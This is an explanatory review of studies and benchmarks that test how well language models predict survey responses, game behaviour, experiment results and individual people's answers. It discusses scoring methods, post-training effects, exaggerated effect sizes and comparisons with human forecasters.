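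The score doesn't measure how far a model's prediction is from a uniform distribution, so 40.80 doesn't support the preprint's interpretation that the model's predictions are closer to uniform than to the human distribution. If people split 70/30 and a model predicts 82/18, the model scores 40, but its prediction is 12 points from the human split and 32 points from an even one. In the later conference version, Hu and colleagues more fairly call the best models' accuracy "meaningful but modest".

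The results also vary widely between datasets. The best models scored about 60 on OpinionQA, but some leading models scored below 0 on ratings of jokes, a questionnaire about manipulating others and a set of moral dilemmas. One likely reason is that the internet has many reports on American opinion polls but very few on how many people find a particular joke funny.

Exam scores are a better guide to how well a model predicts people's responses than to how well it handles open-ended writing. Across eight models, SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on the MMLU-Pro exam, compared with 0.71 for a ranking of chatbots by users' preferences and 0.48 for a mathematics contest. But eight models are too few to establish that knowledge explains the difference, especially since stronger models tend to do better at most things.

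### How post-training helps and hurts

SimBench's main finding is that post-training improves predictions where people agree and worsens them where people are divided. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and sorted the questions by normalised entropy, a measure of disagreement that is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when answers are spread evenly over the options.

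On the questions with the most agreement, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, above which post-training lowered the score. On a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24, and many political questions divide people more evenly.

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by what each kind of training rewards. A base model learns to give some probability to everything that people write, including minority views. Post-training rewards the answers that raters prefer, so the model learns to concentrate its probability on one good answer. Here is an invented example with two yes-or-no questions:

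| People | Base model predicts | SimBench score | Post-trained model predicts | SimBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 70/30 | 44 | 92/8 | 93 |
| 65/35 | 60/40 | 67 | 80/20 | 0 |

The post-trained model identifies the majority on both questions. Its confidence is nearly right on the first, but on the second it predicts an overwhelming majority when the real one is clear but smaller, and it does no better than predicting an even split would.

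Post-training also makes models better at following instructions, so Hu and colleagues used a method called mediation analysis to separate the two effects. They estimated that post-training lowers the normalised entropy of a model's predictions by 0.11. They also estimated that raising this entropy by a full unit would add 15.60 points to the score, if nothing else changed. Multiplying the two gives the cost of concentration, which is 1.74 points before rounding. The rest of the effect was a gain of 6.46 points, which they attribute mainly to better instruction-following:

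6.46 − 1.74 = 4.72

Post-training raises the score by 4.72 points on average but lowers it on the most divisive questions. Some of the 6.46-point gain may come from scoring base and post-trained models differently rather than from better instruction-following.

The trade-off also appears in the raw distances, so the scoring formula alone doesn't explain it. As human answers went from full agreement to an even split, the base models' distance from them fell by about 0.25, while the post-trained models' distance rose by about 0.10. But the base models' advantage on divisive questions may not reflect much knowledge of what divides people, since any spread-out prediction will be close to the answers of a divided public. The best base model scored only 15.90 overall, not far above the uniform guess.

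### What newer models can do

For models newer than those in SimBench, the best evidence uses a different measure. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested sixteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, and expressed their accuracy as a number of survey respondents:

r = V / G

A model is worth r respondents if its estimates are as accurate as those from a random sample of r people. A random sample of n people has an average squared error of V/n, where V is the variance of a single person's answer, so r = V/G, where G is the model's average squared error. On a question that splits people 60/40, a sample of 100 is typically off by about 5 percentage points and a sample of 25 by about 10.

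On 961 questions from seven survey programmes, including OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, Claude Fable 5.2 predicted a population's answers about as accurately as a sample of 23 respondents would, and GPT-6 Astra about as accurately as a sample of 21. Small open models matched samples of 6 to 8. Guessing that every answer was equally common matched a sample of 4, and using another population's real answers to the same question matched a sample of 10.

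The models may have seen some of these results in training, so Bang and colleagues added 250 questions from polls conducted in October and early November 2026, after every model had finished training. On these questions, the models' predictions were about as accurate as surveys of between 7 and 49 respondents. The higher figures are mostly because the new polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better.

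These results suggest progress since SimBench. Claude Fable 5.2's squared error was about a sixth of the uniform guess's (4/23), so its typical error was a little over 40% as large. In SimBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average distance was 55% of the uniform guess's. The comparison is rough because the questions and error measures differ. Progress also varies by topic. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), GPT-5 models averaged 59.9 on the paper's own scale and GPT-4.1 models averaged 57.0, a difference often within the margin of error.

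A model can be accurate on average and still be far off on some questions. A tenth of the questions accounted for half of Claude Fable 5.2's squared error. Checking against a second model is a poor way to find these large errors, because when the best model was off by more than five percentage points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Combining all sixteen models gave predictions as accurate as a sample of 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone.

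Giving the model real answers from the same survey helps much more. On a weekly US poll, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents by itself. This rose to 38.5 when the prompt included results from three other poll questions, and to 50.5 when it included half the poll. A pollster can use a model this way to shorten a questionnaire, but a government with no survey to start from gets only the weaker, unaided prediction.

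### Which groups are hardest to predict

Hu and colleagues also measured how much a model's score changed when it had to predict a subgroup instead of everyone. The loss was largest for groups defined by how religious they are:

| Groups defined by | Change in SimBench score |
|---|---|
| Religiosity or religious practice | −9.91 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −4.97 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.83 |
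| Income or social standing | −4.51 |
| Age | −1.50 |
| Gender | −1.24 |

The questions were chosen because groups differed most on them, so the losses on ordinary questions are probably smaller. The ranking may also partly reflect how much people's answers vary with each label. A model loses little accuracy by ignoring gender if men and women give similar answers, but it will be badly wrong about people's views on religious schools if it ignores how often they pray.

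When a model mispredicts how a group will answer, it has often misjudged the whole population. In the weekly US poll, Claude Fable 5.2's prediction for a group, made without the overall result, was as accurate as surveying 27 people from that group. Using the overall result as the prediction was as accurate as surveying 15. When the prompt included the overall result, the model's prediction was as accurate as surveying 163, because it only had to judge how the group differed from everyone else.

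In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 each country's national result and asked them to predict how particular groups answered. The models correctly predicted whether a group was above or below the national result about 79% to 83% of the time. This was only slightly better than the 77% achieved by a simple statistical method that assumes groups differ from their country as they did in past surveys. Imam's company sells a rival model, so he has no commercial reason to make Claude look good.

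Accuracy also depends on where the population lives. Claude Fable 5.2's predictions were only as accurate as a survey of 13 to 17 people on GlobalOpinionQA, Afrobarometer (which covers Africa) and Latinobarómetro (which covers Latin America). Surveys are scarcer in many of these countries, so good predictions would be more useful there.

### Predicting single respondents across countries

*SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses data from the International Social Survey Programme, which puts the same questions to people in many countries. The benchmark's full dataset has 481,629 respondents and covers ten subjects, from religion to work. The main tests use 5,000 of these respondents, who gave 277,500 answers in total. Each prompt describes one respondent, for example a 31-year-old Australian woman with a partner and no religion, and the model tries to predict her answer.

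Accuracy was generally between 30% and 40%, compared with 22% for random guessing. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 38.5%, and the best open models did about as well. GPT-4o scored 44% on citizenship and 35% on health. Wang and colleagues broke down the results by continent for two subjects, religion and social inequality. On these, models were generally less accurate for Africans than for people in Europe, North America and Oceania.

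SocioBench scores individual answers, so these percentages don't show how well a model would predict a whole country's answers. SocioBench also compares the overall mix of answers. People's answers clustered on a few options, and the models' answers generally clustered more, although Qwen3-32B tended to spread its answers more evenly.

### BehaviorBench's twelve tasks

In BehaviorBench, Huang and colleagues score many of the same predictions at two levels. They check each prediction against what the person did (the individual level), then pool the predictions and compare their distribution with that of the human responses (the distributional level). The data come from an online platform for economic games, a personality survey, research papers published in 2025 and an economics olympiad for school students. The 20 models include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from July 2026, and six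 models trained specially on behavioural data.

The table gives the best result any model achieved on each task. Game choices are on a scale from 0 to 100, and the distances are Wasserstein distances.

| Task | Best individual score | Best distance from human distribution | Distance from resampling humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move in a game, from the rules | – | 16.3 | 2.0 |
| Next move, from the player's earlier rounds | Off by 17.7 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
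| First move, from the player's other games | Off by 24.8 | 10.3 | 1.1 |
| Survey answer, from demographics | 32.4% correct | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Survey answer, from earlier answers | 43.1% correct | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Survey answer, from the other 49 answers | 49.0% correct | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Personality score, from demographics | Off by 6.3 | 3.23 | 0.65 |
| Personality score, from four other scores | Off by 6.0 | 3.60 | 0.65 |
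| Age, from personality | Off by 9.1 years | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| Guessing game against recorded players | 17% won | – | – |
| Next part of a research summary | 0.477 (text similarity) | – | – |
| Economics olympiad | 95.6% correct | – | – |

The last column shows the distance that sampling noise alone produces, which is a practical lower bound for a model. Huang and colleagues report that the best distances average 4.6 times this bound, and conclude that models have substantial room for improvement. Most of that room is in the games, where the best distances are 4.6 to 9.4 times the bound. For the survey answers, they are only 1.3 to 1.7 times the bound, so the best models are close to the limit of what the data can measure.

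A model can do poorly on economics questions and still predict players well. Centaur answered 37.7% of the olympiad questions correctly, but it ranked second of the 20 models at matching human distributions.

In the guessing game, players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. Someone who expects everyone to reason all the way down to zero will lose, because real players stop much earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did best, winning 17% of their sessions. How good that is depends on the number of players, since each of five equally good players would win about 20% of the time, and each of twenty about 5%.

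### Predictions that vary too little

Models rank differently when scored on individuals than when scored on distributions. Claude Opus 5 ranked first on individuals and third on distributions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second on individuals and first on distributions. But GPT-5.6 Sol ranked fourth on individuals and only eleventh on distributions, while Centaur ranked second on distributions and only eighteenth on individuals.

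Much of this is because the models' responses vary less than people's. Among the leading general-purpose models, the standard deviation of responses ranged from 0.53 times the human figure for Claude Opus 5 to 0.70 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Centaur's was 0.93 times. Claude Opus 5 still came closer than Centaur to the human average, missing it by 0.26 standard deviations compared with 0.38.

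The fault is clearest in the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give another. Given only the rules, all nine commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the same distance, 25.8 points, from the human distribution. The simplest explanation is that each model gave the same answer almost every time, probably an even split. Real players range from those who keep everything to those who give a lot away.

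Simulated survey answers also vary less than real ones. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compares the two on 22 questions about matters such as public transport and housing. The average variance was 0.06 for a model without special training and 0.10 for people. The model was much better at predicting which questions would get high ratings than which would divide people. Its ranking of the questions by average answer had a correlation of 0.71 with the real ranking, but its ranking by how much answers varied had a correlation of only 0.31.

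Some compression is reasonable when a model makes predictions about individuals. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash estimate people's personalities from their Reddit posts. The standard deviation of the estimates was only 0.38 to 0.41 times that of people's own reports. But posts reveal only part of a person's personality, and when evidence is weak, staying close to the average reduces error. If the posts explain a quarter of the variation in a trait, the estimates with the smallest squared error have half the standard deviation of the real scores (the square root of a quarter). Many BehaviorBench tasks also ask for predictions about individuals from limited information, which partly explains their low ratios. This reasoning doesn't apply to the dictator game, where the model's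 task was to reproduce the whole range of players.

Asking a model to state the distribution directly helps here too. When Claude Opus 5 predicted personality scores from demographics, this reduced the gap between its distribution and the human one from 4.96 points to 1.25.

### Is 49% a poor score?

Huang and colleagues cite accuracies of 32% to 49% on survey answers as evidence that the benchmark remains difficult. These percentages are hard to judge without knowing how high a simple method and the best possible method would score.

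Random guessing gets 20%, but a better method is to always give the most common answer. If 30% of people choose the most popular option, this method gets 30% without any information about the individual. The best score from demographics alone, 32.4%, may therefore be little better than knowing how the whole population answers. Claude Opus 5 reached 49.0% when given the person's other 49 answers, which is more impressive because it suggests that the model can use what a person has said on one subject to predict what they will say on another.

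The best possible score is also well below 100%, because people are inconsistent. If everyone gave their usual answer 70% of the time, a model that knew everybody's usual answer would be right 70% of the time. If random guessing scored 20%, a model that scored 49% would be 58% of the way from guessing to that ceiling, but only 36% of the way from guessing to 100%. Finding the real ceiling would require asking the same people the same questions again.

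Two results suggest that a good part of the gap comes from missing information about people. Huang and colleagues trained two open models on about 650,000 examples of human behaviour. This brought the models' distributions 46% to 63% closer to the human ones, but improved predictions about individuals by only 4% to 12%. Miranda and Balbi compared small language models with a random forest, a standard statistical method, on a 2020 survey of US voters. The two were about equally accurate on individuals, although only the forest had learned from other respondents' real answers. Neither result is conclusive, because two methods can both overlook the same useful information.

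A low ceiling on accuracy would explain some of the models' errors, but it wouldn't make their predictions safer to use. Someone who relies on a model's prediction of one stranger's answer will still be wrong at least half the time.

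## Can models predict the results of experiments on people?

Given a description of an experiment, the best current models can usually predict the direction of its effect, and their estimates of its size are clearly better than assuming there is no effect. They are much worse at predicting which people will respond most.

Researchers get these predictions in two ways. They can simulate the experiment by having the model answer as people who saw a message and as people who didn't, then comparing the answers. They can also describe the experiment and ask the model to forecast the result.

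### Simulating the experiment

Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer published a large test of the first method in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants in total. Participants read different messages or scenarios and then answered questions. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, recording their plans in advance, which makes it harder to hide interventions that failed.

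To simulate an experiment, GPT-4 receives a description of an imaginary American, the text that participants in one condition saw, and the survey question, and it predicts that person's answer. This is repeated for a set of imaginary people who resemble the US population, and their answers are averaged for each condition. The predicted treatment effect is the difference between the averages for two conditions, so an error that raises both equally cancels out.

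Across 469 effects, GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real results and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects.

GPT-4 may have read about some of these experiments in training, so the team looked separately at studies that nobody had published or posted by the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data largely ends. The correlation remained high, so memory of the results can't explain most of the success. Several open models also did well.

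The team then looked at 15 megastudies, which test many interventions against each other in one large experiment. Across their 606 effects, the correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. One likely reason is that the interventions in a megastudy share a goal and are often similar. Predicting which of two similar vaccination reminders will work better is harder than predicting which opinions are easier to change.

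GPT-4's main fault was predicting effects about twice as large as the real ones, as Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, explains in a commentary on the paper. A researcher who uses such predictions to decide how many people to recruit could recruit too few. An experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. If the model predicts an effect of 0.2, the researcher will recruit 400 people per group. If the true effect is 0.1, she needs 1,600, and with only 400 she will miss it about 70% of the time.

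Halving the predictions would largely correct this. Bickley also notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, which suggests that people and the model make partly different mistakes. The ability also has harmful uses. The team tested whether GPT-4 could be used for one of them, identifying the social media posts most likely to put people off vaccination.

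### Forecasting from a study's plan

Economists often register an experiment before running it, with a description of the intervention, the outcomes and the planned analysis. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave these plans to six models and asked them to predict the results without simulating participants. The experiments covered subjects including AI tutors, job search, HIV medication and prejudice. Their results first became public in 2026, and the models couldn't search the web.

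To score the forecasts, Vivalt had to match questions based on the plans with results from the finished papers. Claude Opus 5 wrote the questions from the plans alone, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. One question was how many percentage points a set of pricing treatments would add to or subtract from the probability that a visitor to a shop buys something. A separate step extracted the results from the papers and paired each question with the closest result. Reviews done without access to the forecasts then rated each pair from 0 to 100 for how well the question and the result matched. Vivalt kept pairs that scored at least 60 and had no clear mismatch, such as a different outcome or time period, and expressed both the forecast and the result in SD units.

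The plans yielded 14,103 questions, but only 1,459, from 36 papers, were kept. For most of the others, the paper contained no single result that answered the question. The findings therefore apply to only about a tenth of the questions, and if papers tend to report the more predictable outcomes, the scores are too high. Vivalt also chose studies with detailed plans, and studies with longer plans tended to be easier to forecast.

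Each model forecast results only from papers released after its own knowledge cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, the newest, this left 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. All six models answered these questions, so their scores on them can be compared directly. The score is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between forecast and result, with each paper counting equally.

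| Forecast | Mean squared error | Reduction compared with predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| Zero every time | 0.040 | – |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 47% |

GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 SD units, compared with 0.082 when the forecast is simply the average effect in the other papers. Comparisons with simple forecasts like this are more informative than the size of the error, because many of the effects are tiny too. GPT-5.1 did clearly worse than the other models, which are too close to rank on 21 papers.

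Part of the remaining error is sampling noise in the reported results, which Vivalt could estimate for 538 of the questions. GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error on those questions was 0.0236, of which about 0.0091 was noise. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.0145, compared with 0.0383 for predicting zero after the same correction. The model's squared error is therefore about 62% lower than that of predicting zero when measured against the true effects, compared with 50% lower when measured against the reported results.

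### Could the models have known the results?

Findings often become public before the paper does, so a model may have seen them even if the paper came out after its training cutoff. Vivalt found results in seminar abstracts, presentation slides and press interviews, and excluded every paper whose results had come out early in this way. Vivalt also asked the models whether they recalled any results. They reported recalling some from the excluded papers but none from the rest. Vivalt then removed the papers that each model had forecast best, up to about half of the sample, in case the model had seen their results. Every model still beat the average effect in the other papers.

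The plans themselves can contain clues. Five of them reported findings from a pilot, a small trial run before the main experiment. One plan, for a study of nursing home admissions, reported racial differences of 11 to 20 percentage points. Excluding papers with pilot findings cuts the newest subset from 862 questions to 251, but GPT-6 Astra's error is still about half that of predicting zero (0.023 compared with 0.044).

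A harder test is whether models can beat a summary of earlier research on the same intervention. Vivalt took an older collection of studies, on questions such as how cash transfers affect school enrolment, and predicted each study's result from the others. The mean squared error was 0.095, much worse than any model's, but the effects in those studies were also larger. Rescaling the effects to match the new sample reduced the error to 0.035. GPT-6 Astra's error was 0.021, and with so few papers, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The models were also tested on different studies, so it remains unclear whether a model's forecast is better than a good review of the evidence, where one exists.

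### The size and certainty of the forecasts

To check whether forecasts are the right size, Vivalt fitted a straight line to a plot of the reported effects against the forecasts. The line has a slope of 1 if the forecasts are the right size on average. A slope of 0.5 would mean that when one forecast is 0.2 higher than another, the real effect is only 0.1 higher, so the forecasts differ twice as much as they should. The slopes for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra were 0.86, 0.90 and 0.86, so these models still slightly exaggerate the differences between interventions.

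A good slope describes forecasts on average, but any single forecast can be far off. Vivalt also asked each model for a range, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the results it considered possible. If the ranges are well calibrated, 80% of results should fall inside them. Between 75% and 83% did for five of the models, but only 65% did for GPT-5.1, so its ranges were too narrow. Forecasts with wider ranges also tended to have larger errors, so a wide range is a useful sign that a forecast may be far off.

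The ranges can change which programme a charity chooses. A charity that can try several programmes cheaply and keep the best one may prefer a programme with an uncertain but possibly large effect to one with a reliable small effect. In Vivalt's data, ranking interventions by the top of the range instead of the average forecast would replace between 21% and 40% of the interventions in the top tenth. However, a wide range may only mean that the planned study is small and its result will be noisy.

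### Why did GPT-4 exaggerate so much more?

The simplest explanation for the gap is that newer models are better. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and the models with slopes near 0.9 are from 2026. The two studies also differ in other ways that could explain it.

One difference is whether the model plays a participant or forecasts the result directly. A model playing a participant who has just read a message about climate change has little to go on except the message, while a real participant may be tired or may have heard the argument many times before. A model forecasting the result can draw on what its training data contains about experiments, including that most interventions have little effect. Vivalt's prompts also included explicit questions about uncertainty, which may encourage caution.

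The experiments also differ. Ashokkumar and colleagues used surveys in which people typically answer soon after reading something, while many of the economics experiments measured outcomes such as employment or savings after a long programme. The plans may also have helped models predict the size of effects, because economists often state how large an effect their study is designed to detect, and a short survey message contains no such hint.

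*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) found that models can exaggerate effects by very different amounts even when the method stays the same. The study simulated the participants of two trials that encouraged vaccination against COVID-19, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants used for testing. GPT-4o predicted 4.2, which is exactly the published estimate for the whole trial, so the result may have been in its training data. It also predicted a rise of 5.7 points from a message about social impact that raised vaccination by only 0.1. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, was close on the payment (5.7) but predicted that a set of arguments with almost no real effect would raise vaccination by 43 points. Halving all these predictions would make the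 ones for the payment less accurate and still leave the largest far too high.

To separate the possible causes, researchers would have to use the same models both to simulate participants and to forecast results directly, on the same experiments. Until they do, the fact that direct forecasts get the size of effects right isn't enough reason to assume that simulations with current models will too.

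### Good averages and single trials

A government usually wants to know the effect of one particular programme, so a model's average accuracy over many experiments is of limited help. In the Ghanaian trial, two cash incentives raised vaccination by 13.3 and 11.2 percentage points, but GPT-4o predicted that they would lower it by 5.5 and 3.9 points. An official who relied on this forecast would have rejected an intervention that probably worked.

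A single trial is also a poor test of a model, because the trial's results are uncertain. Batistoni and colleagues calculated that sampling noise alone could produce a typical error of up to 3.5 points across the five Swedish interventions and 14.3 points across the three Ghanaian ones. GPT-4o's errors were within both limits, at 2.9 and 14.0 points, but a forecast that no intervention would have any effect had smaller errors, at 2.3 and 10.2 points. The team also trained four open models on a sample from each trial. Training made the models' predicted vaccination rates realistic, but their predicted effects were still not measurably better than the forecast of no effect.

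These models are older or smaller than the ones Vivalt tested, so GPT-6 Astra might have done better in Ghana. But Vivalt's results don't rule out errors like this one, because much of the models' average error in that study came from a few papers whose results they forecast badly.

### When the questions are easy

A high correlation can come from questions that almost anyone could answer. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on an unpublished study of anger at work, in which 7,665 people from 23 countries rated a man or woman who reacted to an incident with or without anger. The model forecast 24 effects of anger on the ratings. The average of 50 GPT-4 forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the average forecast of 119 researchers and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

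The study tested whether people judge angry women more harshly than angry men. The researchers expected a clear difference but found only a small one. The 24 effects varied mainly according to which of six qualities people rated, such as warmth, dominance and being out of control. Non-experts can guess that anger makes a person seem more out of control. Lippert and colleagues also asked two groups of volunteers recruited at a university to predict the effects. Individually the volunteers forecast poorly, but the two groups' average forecasts reached correlations of 0.92 and 0.84. GPT-4's correlation of 0.89 is therefore good evidence that it has ordinary social knowledge, but weak evidence that it could have answered the study's question about women and men.

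After making their forecasts, one group of volunteers could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4, and their median squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23. The other group could search the web, and theirs fell from 0.30 to 0.28. Only the first improvement was statistically significant, but the difference between the two improvements could be due to chance.

Predicting only the direction of a result is easier than predicting its size. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) used 1,261 conclusions from 276 economics papers about field experiments, which test interventions in real settings such as workplaces and schools. For each conclusion, the model chose between the true version, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. One question was whether housing vouchers reduce employment, increase it or have no connection with it. GPT-4o, a 2024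 model, chose correctly 78% of the time. Random guessing among all three options would be right 33% of the time, but because published experiments usually report some effect, guessing between only the two options that claim an effect would be right nearly half the time.

The errors were also very consistent. Chen and colleagues put each question to the model 20 times. It was right almost every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong almost every time on 18%. The model was therefore wrong on about one in five of the conclusions it answered consistently, so repeating a question is a poor way to find out whether the answer can be trusted.

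Chen and colleagues argue that complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas cause many of these failures, but their evidence is thin. No topic had a significant effect on accuracy by itself, though some did in combination with tone. For example, when GPT-4o answered without reasoning first, it was more accurate on positive conclusions about ethnicity than on negative ones. Together, topic and tone explained less than 8% of the variation in accuracy for every model. For GPT-4o with reasoning, the most accurate setup, they explained less than 2%, which could be due to chance.

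GPT-4o did best on papers published in 2024, after its training cutoff in October 2023. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that it wasn't reproducing results from its training data. But economists often circulate drafts for years before a journal publishes them, which weakens this evidence. Vivalt's rule is much stricter because it uses the date when any result first appeared in public.

### Who responds, and under what conditions

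The predictions discussed so far are of main effects, the average difference an intervention makes. Models are much worse at predicting interactions, where the effect depends on something else. For example, a message might persuade young people but not old people, or work only when it comes from a doctor.

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with participants simulated by GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. In an earlier version of the study, with 154 experiments, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, according to a summary in the paper *The AI interviewer*. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), which covers 133 published findings about the effects of media, simulated participants reproduced 76% of main effects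 but only 27% of interactions.

Part of this gap may come from flukes in the original experiments, which a model isn't wrong to miss. Detecting an interaction takes many more participants than detecting a main effect, so a published interaction is more likely to be a fluke. Interactions also replicate less often when researchers repeat experiments with people.

Chance findings can't explain everything, however. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to simulate three experiments on foreign policy decisions, and checked whether the size of each effect depended on participants' characteristics, such as their politics or personality. The simulation agreed with the human data in 91 of 108 comparisons (84%), but in all 91, neither showed a clear difference between participants. The human data did show a clear difference in six other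 comparisons, and the simulation missed all six. It also showed eleven differences that the human data didn't. The 84% agreement is therefore no reason to use such a simulation to decide which people need a different message.

### Experiments on groups

Zhu and colleagues mainly wanted to see whether simulation works when people decide together. In the original experiments, some participants discussed the problem online as equals, while others advised a leader who made the final choice. In the simulation, a copy of GPT-4o with its own personal profile played each member. The copies read a shared chat, wrote messages in rounds and then gave their decisions privately.

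Three experiments with two kinds of group gave six effects to compare, and the simulated effect had the same direction as the human one in five of them. This is encouraging but not much evidence, because guessing each direction at random would match at least five about 11% of the time. The clearest success was an experiment in which people took more risks when they read about lives lost than when they read about lives saved. This is one of the most famous findings in psychology, so GPT-4o was almost certainly trained on descriptions of it.

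In another experiment, participants judged whether a military incident was deliberate. People deciding as equals were more likely to suspect hostile intent when the incident had killed someone, but the simulated groups showed no clear effect. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, the copies focused on a phrase in the instructions about lacking further information, and agreed that they should find out more before judging. In this experiment and one of the others, members of simulated groups also ended up with more similar views than real people did. A simulation like this could make a committee look more united than it would be.

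Zhu and colleagues then tested whether simulated participants could improve an estimate from a small human sample. In the individual version of the experiments, estimates from a quarter of the human participants alone had an average error of 0.086. Adding the simulated answers, weighted to suit the data, reduced it to 0.085. When the human sample contained too many people of one type, adding the simulated answers improved the estimate in 41% of trials but made it worse on average.

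### Are human experts any better?

Human experts make some of the same mistakes. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts of research results made on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a public website, between 2020 and 2024. The forecasts covered 100 projects, 66 of which had results. On average, people overestimated how large the effects would be, but their average forecast predicted well which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field didn't help. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) concluded that behavioural scientists overrate their interventions and forecast no better than simple rules.

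GPT-4's exaggeration therefore resembles people's, and may come from the text it was trained on. Much of the writing about experiments is by people who expected them to work, and successful experiments get more attention than failed ones.

How a model compares with experts depends on whether the experts' forecasts are taken individually or averaged. In the study of anger at work, an individual researcher's forecasts had an average correlation of 0.61 with the results, while the average of all 119 researchers' forecasts had a correlation of 0.87. Single GPT-4 forecasts had an average correlation of 0.75, which was better than a typical researcher but worse than the whole group. Few organisations can ask a hundred researchers before each decision, so the comparison with an individual researcher is often more relevant.

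The newest models can't be compared with people in this way, because Vivalt didn't collect human forecasts of the same results. The models' confidence does seem to be a better guide to accuracy than people's. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate, whereas the models' more confident forecasts had smaller errors. These findings aren't strictly equivalent, because the first compares different people and the second compares different questions.

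DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking human forecasts to correct for optimism and giving more weight to forecasters with good records. Shrinking can also help with models. Halving GPT-4's predictions would have worked well for American survey experiments, but nobody could have told from those results that its successor would get the direction of the effect wrong for cash payments in Ghana.

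## Can models predict what a particular person will say or do?

A current model can predict about 69% of a person's answers to a general survey from the transcript of a two-hour interview with that person, and about 60% from demographics alone. Models do much worse at predicting how someone will respond to an unfamiliar study or what they will do with money.

Predicting one person is harder than predicting a population, partly because people who fit the same description differ. Suppose 60% of married, churchgoing nurses in their forties support a policy. A model that predicts a 60/40 split is exactly right about the group, but without more information about a particular nurse, its best prediction for her will be wrong 40% of the time. People are also inconsistent, so she may answer the same question differently in two weeks. More information about her helps distinguish her from similar nurses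 but does little to help predict when her answers will change.

### Simulating a thousand people from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built an AI interviewer that talked with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. It followed a script sociologists had written for another project and added its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), filled in a personality questionnaire and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

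To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole transcript into a model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. In the original 2024 version, GPT-4o matched participants' survey answers 68.85% of the time. The participants matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Park and colleagues divide the first figure by the second to get what they call normalised accuracy:

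0.6885 / 0.8125 = 0.85

The often-quoted figure of 85% comes from dividing a simulation's accuracy by how consistently the person repeats their own answers. For example, Maria answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. Her simulation matches 68 of her original answers, so its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 0.85. Her brother repeats only 60 of his 100 answers, and his simulation matches 51 of the originals. Its normalised accuracy is also 0.85, although it gets 49 of his answers wrong.

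In a new version from November 2026, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions. The last column of the table shows each accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency.

| Information about the person | Answers predicted correctly | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common answer) | 59.3% | 0.75 |
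| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

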